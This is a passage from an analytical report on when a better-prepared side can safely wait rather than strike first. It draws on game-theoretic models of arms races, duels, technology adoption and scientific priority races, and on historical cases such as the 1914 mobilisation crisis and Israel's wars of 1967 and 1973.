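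In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling proposed designing forces to react slowly. They would be good at waiting out a crisis and punishing an attacker afterwards, but poor at starting a war. Such forces may cost more because they need expensive command systems and protection, and a rival may mistake the higher spending for preparation to attack. Schelling thought the policy might be worth following alone, but saw more reason to follow it if the other side did too, because an enemy that builds for a sudden attack creates a temptation to strike its forces before they leave the ground.

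### Building enough to withstand a hidden start

Rivals also face the waiting problem over years, as they decide how many weapons to build. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that choose in each period whether to add a unit of arms. Each then sees the other's choice and decides whether to attack. Weapons accumulate, and in the simplest version an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's weapons. Within a period, one state can build while the other is unaware and does nothing. Fearon calls the length of this period breakout time, but it is close to what this report calls a detection lag.

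Both states build weapons until neither could attack successfully by secretly building one more. If an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender, each state stops at one, since a rival that secretly built a second would lead by only two to one. If an attacker needs twice as many, that lead would be enough, so each state builds two, and a secret third weapon would give a lead of only three to two. If an attacker needs one and a half times as many, three to two would be enough, so each state builds three, and a secret fourth would give a lead of only 1.33 to one.

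Worse monitoring raises the number of weapons both sides need before they can safely stop. If each state in the last case could build two units before the other noticed, each would need six to be equally safe. Rivals can make up for slow detection with more weapons, although both would be better off spending the money on something else. Like Fearon's two gunslingers, they cannot just agree to stop at a lower level, because neither could trust the other to keep the deal. Fearon suggested that arms control might do more good by improving monitoring, which would let both stop safely with fewer weapons.

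Building up to the safe level can itself cause a war if it is expensive enough. In a version where the larger force is more likely, but not certain, to win, Fearon worked through a case where the safe level was six units each. States that began with three or fewer preferred to fight immediately at even odds, while states that began with four or five preferred to finish building.

If one state builds weapons much faster than the other, it attacks at the outset. Suppose conquering its rival would raise a state's income from 1 to 1.5, and its chance of winning is its share of all the weapons. A state that builds twice as fast wins two times in three, so attacking is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, the same as peace. If it builds any faster than that, it prefers to attack in the first period. Waiting would not improve its odds, because the ratio of weapons stays the same while both keep building.

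With a smaller difference, both states build for certain at first, then reach a point where the only stable outcome is for each to choose at random whether to build. If the faster state were sure to keep building, the slower one would build too, to prevent an attack. But if the slower state were sure to build, the faster one would gain nothing by building and would save its money. The slower state would then have no need to build, but if it stopped, the faster one could build once and attack. Each state therefore builds with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between building and not building. War follows if the faster state happens to build when the slower one does not.

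In Fearon's interpretation, each leader makes a definite choice rather than a random one, but it depends on private things, such as a taste for risk or an aversion to spending, which the rival cannot observe. Neither side can therefore be sure whether the other will keep building. Fearon did not calculate how often this leads to war between states that build at different speeds, and he called that part of the work more preliminary than the rest. He did give five worked examples of a related case, in which a state that wants territory faces one that only wants safety. In these, the overall chance of war was between about 0.2 and 1.5 per cent, but if both states had armed in the first round, the chance of war from that point on ranged from about 2.5 to 46 per cent.

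### Why a side that can wait may still attack

Being able to wait safely removes most of A's preemptive motive but leaves its predatory motive intact. If A starts preparing today and B notices two weeks later, A will be ready in week 3 and B not until week 10, so A will have seven weeks to attack an unready army.

A keeps part of its advantage even if it waits. If B starts first and A notices after two weeks, A is ready in week 5 and B in week 8, so A can still strike up to three weeks before B is ready. This gives a cautious A good reason to wait, since it can hold this smaller advantage in reserve and use it only if B seems to be preparing for war. The situation is much less comfortable for B, because mobilising openly, even for its own defence, may alarm an army that can reach the field first. B therefore has reason to hide its preparations or make them in quiet times, and either would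 make waiting unsafe for A.

Schelling described how strong the temptation could become in a world without nuclear weapons, where countries still knew how to make them. If war threatened, the side that expected to rebuild a small arsenal first could expect to dominate the other, whether rebuilding took days or months. Each side would want to wreck the other's nuclear plants before they produced anything, and could try with ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs. To win, a country would only have to protect its own plants long enough to finish first.

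## How long should the better-prepared side hold back if waiting improves its own move?

A side that can still respond after its rival moves has little to lose by waiting. In races that the first successful move decides, the reason to wait is that the move improves with time. An inventor who files for a patent this month shuts out a rival who would have filed next month, but a patent on a half-finished idea may be worth little. The better-prepared side has to weigh how much another day of work would improve its move against the chance that its rival will move that day.

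### A duel with one shot each

In a duel, one of the earliest games that theorists analysed, two people with one bullet each walk towards each other, and each becomes more likely to hit as they get closer. In a *noisy duel*, each can hear the other fire, so if one fires and misses, the other can keep walking until a hit is certain.

Call the duellists A and B, and let *a* and *b* be their chances of hitting at a given moment. If A fires now, it wins with probability *a*. If A holds back and B fires now, A wins only if B misses, which has probability 1 − *b*. Firing before B is therefore at least as good for A once *a* reaches 1 − *b*, or in other words once

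*a* + *b* ≥ 1.

B compares *b* with 1 − *a* and reaches the same condition. Until the two chances add up to 1, each duellist would rather be shot at than shoot, so neither fires. After that, each would rather shoot just before the other does, so both should fire when *a* + *b* = 1.

Suppose each duellist's chance of hitting rises by 10 percentage points a day, starting from zero. They fire on day 5, when each has a 50 per cent chance. On day 4 a shot would win 40 per cent of the time, while letting the other shoot would win 60 per cent. On day 6 these figures are reversed.

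If B gains only 5 points a day, the two sides' chances of hitting add up to 100 per cent after 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7 days, when A has a 67 per cent chance and B has 33 per cent. With no rival, A would wait until day 10 and be certain to hit. Even a rival half as fast makes A fire more than three days earlier, because by day 8 that rival would have a 40 per cent chance of hitting. B is willing to fire with a one-in-three chance because its prospects only get worse if it waits. By day 8, A would have an 80 per cent chance of hitting it. Against a rival that gains 1 point a day, A can wait until about day 9.

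If B gains 10 points a day and A's own gain rises from 10 to 20, the time to fire comes earlier, on day 3.3 instead of day 5, but A's chance of hitting rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The faster side holds back in the sense that it makes a better move, though it may do so sooner.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) applies the same rule to duellists of unequal skill, then analyses duellists who misjudge each other. In the example above, overrating B lowers A's chance of winning more than underrating it does. If A thinks that B gains 10 points a day when it really gains 5, A fires on day 5 and wins 50 per cent of the time instead of 67. If A thinks that B gains only 2.5, it plans to wait until day 8. B's best reply is to fire just before then, with a 40 per cent chance of hitting, so A still wins 60 per cent of the time. If B doesn't notice the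 mistake, it fires on day 6.7 and A's chance of winning stays at 67 per cent.

The rule changes slightly if the duellists take turns. In *Learning Optimal Strategies in a Duel Game* (2025), a duellist either shoots or steps forward on each turn, and should shoot once its chance of hitting now plus its rival's chance on the next turn reaches 100 per cent. In one example, the worse shot has the turn at four steps with a 25 per cent chance, and the better shot would have a 58 per cent chance at three steps. These add up to only 83 per cent, so the worse shot steps forward and the better one then fires.

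The results so far assume that each side hears the other's shot. *Duel*, Yanovskaya's encyclopedia entry, also defines a silent duel, in which neither side knows whether the other has fired. A duellist who waits can no longer tell when it is safe to walk up to the rival, and if its firing date is predictable, the rival can fire just before it. If each side's chance of hitting rises by 10 percentage points a day, and both surviving counts as a draw, each should fire at a random moment between day 3.3 and day 10, with earlier moments more likely. Each then has a 50% chance of having fired by about day 4.5.

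### Paying to be first

A new technology often becomes cheaper to adopt every year, but the firm that adopts it first may earn more. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed how two firms choose when to adopt. Economists call this a *preemption game*, and preemption models of advanced AI start from the same trade-off between moving early and waiting to make a better move.

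In an invented example, a product will sell for ten more years. Adopting a new process costs the square of the number of years left, so 100 now, 64 in year 2, 25 in year 5 and 4 in year 8. A firm earns 10 a year if it alone has the process, 4 if both firms have it, and nothing if it lacks the process.

If the firms had agreed who would go first, that firm would adopt in year 5. Waiting from year 4 to year 5 saves it 11, more than the 10 it would have earned, but waiting another year would save only 9. The other firm would adopt in year 8. The first firm would earn 10 a year for three years and 4 a year for two, leaving 13 after its cost of 25. The second would earn 4 a year for two years, leaving 4 after its cost of 4.

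Without an agreement, each firm would rather adopt slightly before year 5 than let the other go first, then slightly before that, and so on. The rush stops at year 2, when going first brings six years at 10 and two at 4, minus 64, for a net gain of 4, the same as going second. Fudenberg and Tirole called this rent equalization: firms that fear being beaten adopt earlier and earlier until moving first is worth no more than moving second. They found that with more than two firms, the gains need not be equal.

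They also found that both firms may adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. Suppose that each firm already earns 3 a year from an older process. A firm that alone has the new process earns 5 a year, firms that both have it earn 4 each, and a firm left with the old one earns nothing. From year 8 onwards, either firm would copy the other at once, so going first would bring no time alone. If each expects the other to wait until halfway through year 10, both wait and each makes about 30 over the whole period, since going first would bring at most 28. But if each expects the other to rush, one of them adopts after seven years and each makes only 25.

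### When the rival is weaker

Pawlina and Kort (2004), in *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, studied two firms with different investment costs, perhaps because one cannot borrow as cheaply or has equipment that is harder to upgrade. In their model the market grows unpredictably, so each firm waits for a certain level of demand rather than a date. When the firms race to invest first, the one with the lower cost always does so, however small its advantage. It invests at its own ideal moment or when its rival would first gain from going first, whichever comes earlier.

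The first of the two examples above, in which the firms had no earlier profits, can illustrate this. Suppose that firm B has to pay more than firm A for the new process in every year:

| B's extra cost | Year when B would first gain from going first | Year when A adopts | What A ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 4 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5 | 17 |
| 100% | Never | 5 | 19 |

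A small disadvantage for B lets A wait two more years. When the disadvantage is 50 per cent, A adopts in its ideal year because B would not yet want to go first. At 75 per cent or more, B would never do better by going first than by waiting for the process to become cheap, so A can act as if it were alone.

In the duel, by contrast, even a very slow rival makes A shoot a little earlier. The difference is what B gets for coming second. A firm that adopts late still earns something, so a weak firm prefers to let the strong one go first and pay the high early price. A duellist who lets the other fire at close range will probably die, so it will risk a shot that is unlikely to hit. The better-prepared side can therefore wait more safely when its rival would still gain something by coming second.

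A wider cost gap does not always lengthen the wait, however. When the gap and the gain from going first are both small, Pawlina and Kort's firms invest late and together, as in the 30-point outcome above. If the weaker firm's costs rise a little, it would take longer to copy the stronger firm, which makes going first more attractive. The weaker firm anticipates this and would try to invest first, so the stronger firm has to invest early, and both lose value. A further rise in the weaker firm's costs helps both firms, because the stronger one faces less risk that its rival will invest first and can wait longer, and the weaker one keeps its old profits in the meantime.

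Being known as the stronger side is also valuable in itself. In one example, two firms each face a cost of $120 million, and the government offers to cut it to $100 million for one of them. Because the firms would not invest for some time, the saving is worth only about $7.1 million today. Yet each firm would pay up to $10.2 million for the subsidy, since the winner gets to go first and the loser knows it. A less predictable market makes both firms wait longer and reduces the cost advantage a firm needs before it can ignore its rival.

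### When neither side can see the other's progress

All these firms know exactly how far along their rivals are. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, removed that assumption. Each of their two players has a result that improves in random jumps the other cannot see. Either player can end the game at any time by cashing in its current result, for example by applying for a patent. Until then, each player knows only that its rival has not yet moved.

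In the calculated equilibria, each player moves once its result passes a threshold, and the threshold falls over time. A firm that would have held out for a result worth 100 in the first year might settle for 60 in the third. The longer the game has lasted, the more likely the rival has something nearly good enough to use, so each player worries more about being beaten.

Even so, under fairly general conditions the players wait longer on average than they would if each could see the other's results. When results are visible, each player sees that the other is nearly ready and moves sooner, which leads the other to move sooner still. The centipede game is an extreme case. Two players take turns choosing whether to add a dollar to the other's account or end the game and keep their own. The accounts grow as long as both continue, but each expects the other to stop on the next turn, so the first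 player stops at once. Secrecy weakens this reasoning because neither player knows how close the other is to moving.

Seeing a rival's progress therefore lets a side wait in one kind of race and pushes it to move earlier in the other. The army that needed three weeks could wait because it saw its neighbour's preparations early enough to counter them. A side that cannot counter its rival's move can only respond to the rival's progress by moving earlier. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that firms whose results are likely to leak may hurry to patent minor inventions.

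Secrecy does not entirely remove the haste. A team that shared all the proceeds would not fear being beaten, so it would wait longer than the competitors do, at least when each player's payoff depends only on its own result. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, also found that secrecy reduces the loss from rushing when a player does not know whether a rival has appeared.

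### How much competing scientists hurry

Scientists face this choice whenever more work would improve a promising result. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, modelled researchers who make breakthroughs in private and then decide how long to let the idea mature before publishing. If second place is worth nothing, waiting is worthwhile when another week of work would make a paper 3 per cent more valuable and carries a 2 per cent risk that a rival will publish first. Once the weekly gain has fallen to 1 per cent, with the risk unchanged, publishing is better.

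When researchers differ in ability, the one who makes discoveries faster also lets them mature for longer, much as the better shot in an unequal duel waits for better odds. The faster researcher can wait because a slower rival probably hasn't made the same discovery yet, while the slower one has to assume that the rival may already be refining the same idea.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this haste using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. To find a structure, a biologist grows a crystal of the protein, passes X-rays through it and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more careful modelling take time, and the archive scores every structure on how precise it is and how well it fits the data. Few other fields have a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how interesting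 the result is.

The main sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each would attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones, at the 10th. Teams raced to solve about 6 per cent of the unpromising proteins, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for promising ones. A project typically took 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the result. Biologists finished the promising structures about two and a half months faster than the unpromising ones, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

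The difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, since allowing for their size and complexity reduced it by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared other teams with the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that aim to cover as many proteins as possible. The consortia published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for other teams, so they had less reason to care about being first. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, and their quality fell off less. The difference between the two groups' patterns puts the effect of competition at about four months less work and 0.4 standard deviations lower quality. Hill and Stein consider this quality estimate conservative, since the consortia may have felt some competition too.

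They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, about a tenth of those they had contacted. Each imagined having preliminary results for a project. Those told that a competing team was very unlikely said they would need 17 months to finish, and those told that one was very likely said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, with a 5 to 10 per cent drop in repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. The question was hypothetical, but researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would hurry.

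Scientists hurry even though second place is still worth a good deal. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a protein structure received 21 per cent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. If citations were all that mattered, a 2 per cent weekly risk of being beaten would reduce a paper's expected value by only about 0.4 per cent a week, and a team would do best to keep improving the paper until the weekly gain fell to that level. Scientists may hurry more than this because being beaten also harms their careers and reputations, or because they overestimate the risk, as the duellist who fired on day 5 did. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. They also do not record which team in a race could work faster, so they can't test the prediction that quicker researchers wait longer.

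Other biologists later deposited better versions of many rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap between the original quality and what Hill and Stein would have expected without competition. But an improvement usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. In their illustration, a team could produce a good structure in a year or a poorer one in six months. If the first team rushed, a second team would need a full year to produce the good version, so the two teams would spend eighteen months on what one could have done in twelve. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

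## What did states do when their armies needed different times to mobilise?

Testing the waiting condition on a real crisis requires the faster side's detection lag, its lead time and its rival's lead time. Historians can estimate all three for July 1914, because Europe's general staffs had calculated to the day how long one another's mobilisation would take. The figures for Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 are rougher, but the two wars are useful for comparison because Israel made opposite choices in them.

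### The timetables of 1914

In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary faced an alliance of France and Russia, which Britain might join. The continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. To mobilise, they called up reservists and sent them to the frontier by train with their horses, guns and food.

1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), an encyclopedia article, gives the times that Russian planners and their French allies worked with:

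| Army | Days needed to mobilise |
|---|---|
| Germany, against Russia | 12 |
| Austria-Hungary | 16 |
| Russia, as estimated in 1911 | 16 to 18 |
| Russia, as estimated in 1913 | 13 to 15 |
| Russian troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia | 40 |

In 1906 German intelligence estimated that Russia would need thirty days to mobilise. Alfred von Schlieffen, the general behind Germany's war plan, assumed that Russia could not attack for about six weeks, according to the popular history site Mental Floss. That would give Germany time to defeat France and then move its troops east. In 1912 Russia's generals promised France that they would attack Germany within fifteen days of mobilising, and they adopted a plan to advance before all their troops had arrived.

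The plan still guided Germany in 1914. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains that it depended on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. Germany would leave its eastern border thinly defended, send most of its army west, and hope to defeat France before the whole Russian army was in the field. Because Germany had already allotted the time it gained from mobilising faster to the war against France, it could not use those weeks to wait and see what Russia would do. Each day that Russia prepared without a German response left one day less to defeat France.

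### From the ultimatum to the war

The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. *July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer on 1914-1918-online, describes how Austria-Hungary secured Germany's promise of support on 5 July and then wrote an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to refuse. Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum on the evening of 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply.

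| Date | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia's ministers resolve to stand by Serbia and order secret preparatory measures, which begin early on 26 July. France starts its own preliminary measures. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary only. Germany warns that it will mobilise in reply. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation at 6 p.m. |
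| 31 July | Germany orders preliminary mobilisation at 1 p.m. and sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilisation. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2–4 August | Germany invades Luxembourg, declares war on France and invades Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

A wartime British chronology, reproduced in *On This Day*, puts the French order of 1 August only eighty minutes before the German one.

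Russia used preparatory measures to try to shorten its lead time before its rivals noticed. Rules the tsar approved in 1913 for a "period preparatory to war" allowed the army to start some of the work early, so that it could mobilise faster when the order came. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended clever diplomacy to calm the enemy's fears in the meantime. On 30 July 1914 the French government advised the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace, but to continue them.

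Russia's preparations in July 1914 did not stay secret for long. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, used older histories to work out how long countries took to detect each other's preparations. Russia sent out its first preparatory orders on the afternoon of 25 July. Reports reached Berlin early the next day, and German intelligence was sure of them by the afternoon of 27 July, about two days after the orders. It confirmed Russia's general mobilisation of 30 July in under eighteen hours. Allowing for the time governments took to respond, Van Evera estimated that a country could gain at most two to four days by mobilising before a rival that was about to do so.

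German generals thought a few days mattered a great deal. On 29 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, sent the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, a memorandum translated as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914). Russia, he wrote, could truthfully say that it had not mobilised, yet it was preparing so thoroughly that its army could advance a few days after the announcement. If this went on, Germany's neighbours would be able to mobilise faster than Germany could, and its army, the fastest in Europe, could lose its advantage while the government was still in talks.

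### Did the timetables cause the war?

Schelling thought the machinery of mobilisation did much to cause the war. In the extracts from *Arms and Influence* on Isegoria, he observed that mobilisation was hard to pause because stopping the trains would throw the whole schedule into confusion. Russia's generals ran into this problem when their government decided to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. They had no plan for this and warned that improvising one would wreck the timetable for a later mobilisation against Germany. Russia's leaders believed they had to choose between general mobilisation and backing down.

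Van Evera put more weight on what the generals believed about war. By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, but most European officers were convinced that the attacker would win quickly. If they were right, a short delay could be fatal. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Over the two to four days that a rival could gain, that comes to between 20 and 48 miles. Erich von Falkenhayn, a German general, thought Germany could start two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner. His reasoning matches the waiting condition, though he argued for moving first at other moments in the crisis.

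Fear of secret preparations added to the haste. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilised near the Russian border without Russian intelligence noticing, and Russia's commanders did not want to miss such preparations again. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, feared that Germany could quietly call up much of its army by sending each reservist a personal notice. He seems to have hoped that Russia could conceal its own general mobilisation too, but the morning after the order, the German ambassador brought one of the red posters announcing it to the Russian foreign ministry.

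Van Evera concluded that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". He counted a country as preempting if it mobilised to forestall a rival's mobilisation, even if it did not intend to shoot first. The description fits Russia and France better than it fits Germany, whose generals did not expect anyone to mobilise in secret for long. But Germany had another reason for haste. Its plan required troops to capture intact the bridges and tunnels at Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a vital railway junction, and they could do that only by surprising the Belgians. Russia's army could mobilise and then stay behind its own border, as Russian ministers kept pointing out, but Germany's plan left almost no time between mobilising and invading.

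The plan also left little room to change course. On 1 August a misunderstanding led the Kaiser to hope that Britain might stay neutral, and he asked Moltke to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

Trachtenberg doubts that leaders lost control in this way. He argues that Russia's ministers knew on 24 and 25 July that their preparations might provoke Germany, and tried to hide them for that reason. He also points out that the threat of war made governments willing to bargain. Bethmann Hollweg had assumed that Russia was bluffing, but changed his mind on 29 July when he learned that it had mobilised against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he told the Austrians to accept a negotiated settlement. Britain's foreign secretary became more active at the same time. Russia's general mobilisation then ended the talks before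 they could succeed. Trachtenberg accepts that part of the timetable argument, but he thinks the talks would hardly have begun without the earlier military measures.

Van Evera interpreted the same night differently, arguing that Germany had apparently decided to attack once it heard of Russia's partial mobilisation, before anyone in Berlin knew of the general one. If so, it made little difference that Russia had no workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, went further and argued that the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction because Germany already preferred a continental war to a settlement.

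The mobilisation timetables explain the haste of the last week before the war better than they explain why the war happened. No great power had begun to mobilise when Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever followed, or when Austria-Hungary wrote an ultimatum designed to be rejected. Leaders in Vienna and Berlin therefore accepted the risk of a European war before the timetables put them under pressure. The railway schedules then left other governments very little time to dissuade them.

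The fighting also suggests that the generals had overrated the value of a head start. Russia invaded East Prussia in August, as it had promised, with seventeen and a half infantry divisions and eight and a half cavalry divisions. Germany defended the province with fifteen infantry divisions and one cavalry division, and won. Russia's larger offensive, against Austria-Hungary, began 24 days after mobilisation, according to 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)*. The German plan failed in the west, where the French and British stopped the invasion in September. The early Russian attack that German planners had feared did not bring the disaster they expected, although one campaign cannot prove that Germany could have defended itself against both enemies.

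### June 1967: ready too soon

In 1966 Schelling described a choice that Israel would face a year later. If its neighbours prepared to attack, Israel would first have to decide whether to call up its reserves. Once it had, it could strike before the enemy had assembled, or wait and try to negotiate a return to normal on both sides.

Israel could expand its small standing army to roughly a quarter of a million soldiers in two or three days. Egypt had a large standing army, which began moving into the Sinai desert, on Israel's southern border, on 14 May 1967. Egypt did not try to hide the movement, so Israel's detection lag was about a day. Over the next nine days Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told the United Nations to remove its peacekeepers from the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port. By the end of May Egypt had about 100,000 soldiers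 in the Sinai, and Israel had called up most of its reservists.

Israel had thus mobilised in time, but it could not stay mobilised for long because it soon ran short of drivers, factory workers and farm hands. Egypt's soldiers were mostly regulars and conscripts, who could stay in the desert much longer. Waiting also hurt Israel diplomatically. On 28 May the Israeli cabinet split evenly on whether to attack, and agreed to give the United States time to get the straits reopened. Two days later Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

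Israel's cabinet decided on war on 4 June. The next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed about 300 Egyptian planes, most of them on the ground, and attacked the Jordanian and Syrian air forces later that day. A Hoover Institution article calls the strikes a devastating success.

These raids show why a single lead time for each country can mislead. Israel's ground forces needed two or three days to assemble and Egypt's needed a couple of weeks, but either air force could take off within minutes and catch the other's planes on the ground. Mobilising reservists quickly did nothing to protect Israel's airfields. Israel could tolerate Egypt going first on the ground, but both sides had strong reasons to strike early in the air.

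American intelligence analysts told President Johnson before the 1967 war that Israel would win whoever attacked first. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli government days before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. If the analysts were right, striking first gave Israel a quicker victory with fewer losses but was not necessary for its survival. Israel's leaders could not be sure of that at the time, and their generals were telling them that each week of delay would mean more deaths.

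### October 1973: ten hours' warning

After 1967 Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft and, with Soviet help, a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles near the Suez Canal, which had become the front line. Israel still relied on reserves that took two or three days to reach the front. Its military intelligence service had assured the government of at least 48 hours' warning.

Israeli officers watched Egyptian and Syrian troops gather through September and early October. Egypt said it was holding an exercise, and it had called up and released reservists so often that year that another call-up did not look unusual. In the spring Israel had taken expensive precautions, including calling up some of its own reservists, against an attack that never came. Its intelligence chiefs, who had argued that Egypt would not go to war yet, gained authority as a result.

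At about four in the morning on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service reported from London that Egypt and Syria would attack at sunset. His source was an Egyptian close to his country's leaders. The attack came at two in the afternoon, so Israel had about ten hours' warning.

The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for a large mobilisation and permission to bomb Syria before the attack began. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed the strike and wanted to call up fewer men. Golda Meir, the prime minister, approved calling up about 100,000 reservists but refused the strike. She wrote in her memoirs that nobody could know how the war would go, that Israel might need help, and that no one would give it any if it had fired first. She was thinking mainly of the United States, and that morning she told its ambassador that Israel would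 not start the war.

The first days went badly for Israel. About 450 Israeli soldiers held the forts along the canal when tens of thousands of Egyptians crossed it. On the Golan Heights, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks faced more than a thousand Syrian ones, and the Syrians nearly broke through before the reserves arrived. On 14 October the United States began a large airlift of weapons and ammunition to Israel. By the end of the month Israel had driven the Syrians back and had troops on the Egyptian side of the canal. More than 2,500 Israelis died in the war.

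Nobody can show that the United States would have withheld the airlift if Israel had struck first, though American officials had warned Israel against it. It is also uncertain how much Meir's refusal to strike hurt Israel militarily. Bombing Syria at noon would have disrupted the attack there, but it would not have brought reservists to the front any sooner. Egypt's sheltered aircraft and missiles made it unlikely that Israel could repeat its air strike of 5 June 1967. The late mobilisation probably did more damage than the decision not to strike.

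### How rare are preemptive wars?

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 to see how often the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. An article from the Carnegie Council, which studies ethics in international affairs, reports that he found three cases: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. The standard catalogue at the time listed 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980, so his cases make up fewer than one in twenty.

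Another scholar could easily reach a different number. RAND thought that only 1967 was unambiguous, and even that case looks weaker if Nasser was not about to attack. As Copeland argued, Germany may have wanted war in 1914 for other reasons. But Van Evera's *Causes of War* lists seven major wars since 1740 that plausibly arose from a real or imagined first-move advantage, including Reiter's three, Germany's attack on Norway in 1940 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The list is longer because Van Evera also counts the indirect effects of such an advantage. For example, a state that fears preemption hides its strength and its grievances, so its rivals misjudge it. He still agrees that two sides rarely frighten each other into attacking in the way Schelling described with the householder and the burglar.

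Reiter's explanation for the rarity of preemptive war was largely political. A state that strikes first may lose allies and support at home, and leaders often decide that this loss would outweigh the military advantage. Meir made that judgement. Similar concerns influenced leaders even in 1914. The French government kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border and delayed full mobilisation, partly so that Britain would see France as the victim. Germany's chancellor also wanted Russia to mobilise first, so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves.

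Reiter's count of three preemptive wars since 1816 leaves out crises in which a government was tempted to attack first but held back. The Soviet Union apparently avoided drastic alert measures during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Schelling thought it may have done so deliberately, to keep the crisis from getting worse. The count also doesn't show how often states escaped the temptation by building forces that could survive a first strike. Three wars would be reassuring if governments had feared an imminent attack five hundred times in that period, but alarming if they had feared one only six times. To learn how often such fear led to preemption, a researcher would have to count the times governments feared an attack and then see how often they attacked first.

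### Would the waiting condition have predicted these choices?

For the armies in these three crises, the condition gives the following answers:

| Who might wait, and for whom | Time to notice and respond | Time the rival needed | Was waiting safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany for Russia, 1914 | 2 + 12 = 14 days | 13 to 15 days | Barely, if at all |
| Austria-Hungary for Russia, 1914 | 2 + 16 = 18 days | 13 to 15 days | No |
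| Israel for Egypt, on the ground, 1967 | 1 + 2 or 3 = 3 or 4 days | About two weeks | Yes |
| Israel for Egypt and Syria, from the warning, 1973 | 2 or 3 days | 10 hours | No |

The two days in the German row are the time between the Russian and German orders for general mobilisation, and the Austrian row assumes the same delay. The Russian figure leaves out the preparatory measures. If these saved Russia three days, it needed only ten to twelve days after its announcement, and Germany's fourteen days were too many. Russia also became dangerous long before its most distant troops arrived on the fortieth day. An estimate based on when the whole Russian army would arrive would have given Germany almost four weeks to spare.

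The condition best fits 1973, when Israel recognised the attack too late for its speed to make up the delay. However, Israel had seen the troops weeks earlier and was late only in believing they would attack, so its detection lag, strictly defined, was short.

In 1967 the condition held for ground forces, but Israel attacked anyway. The calculation leaves out the cost of staying mobilised, the speed of aircraft, and the fact that Jordan joined Egypt while Israel waited. It also leaves out Germany's commitments in 1914. Germany had promised to protect an ally that mobilised more slowly, and it planned to use the weeks it gained by mobilising faster than Russia to beat France. If Germany had planned only to defend itself in the east, the same railways and the same twelve days would have given it more reason to wait.

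## What happens when the faster side's lead is shrinking?

In the years before 1914, Germany's lead over Russia in mobilising shrank from more than two weeks to a few days. In December 1912 Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable, and the sooner the better. Although Russia was not about to attack that winter, Moltke worried that in the years ahead Germany might no longer have time to defeat France before Russia was ready.

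The two armies in the opening example can face the same problem. Suppose that B is building railways that will cut its lead time from eight weeks to three within two years. This year A can let B start first and still be ready in time. Once the railways open, A can no longer wait, and it will have lost its chance to attack while B still needs eight weeks to assemble an army. A therefore has a reason to attack this year even if it is certain that B has no plans to attack. B could offer a generous treaty to calm A, but A may doubt that B will keep it once the railways have made B stronger.

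### Why a rising rival's promises are worth little

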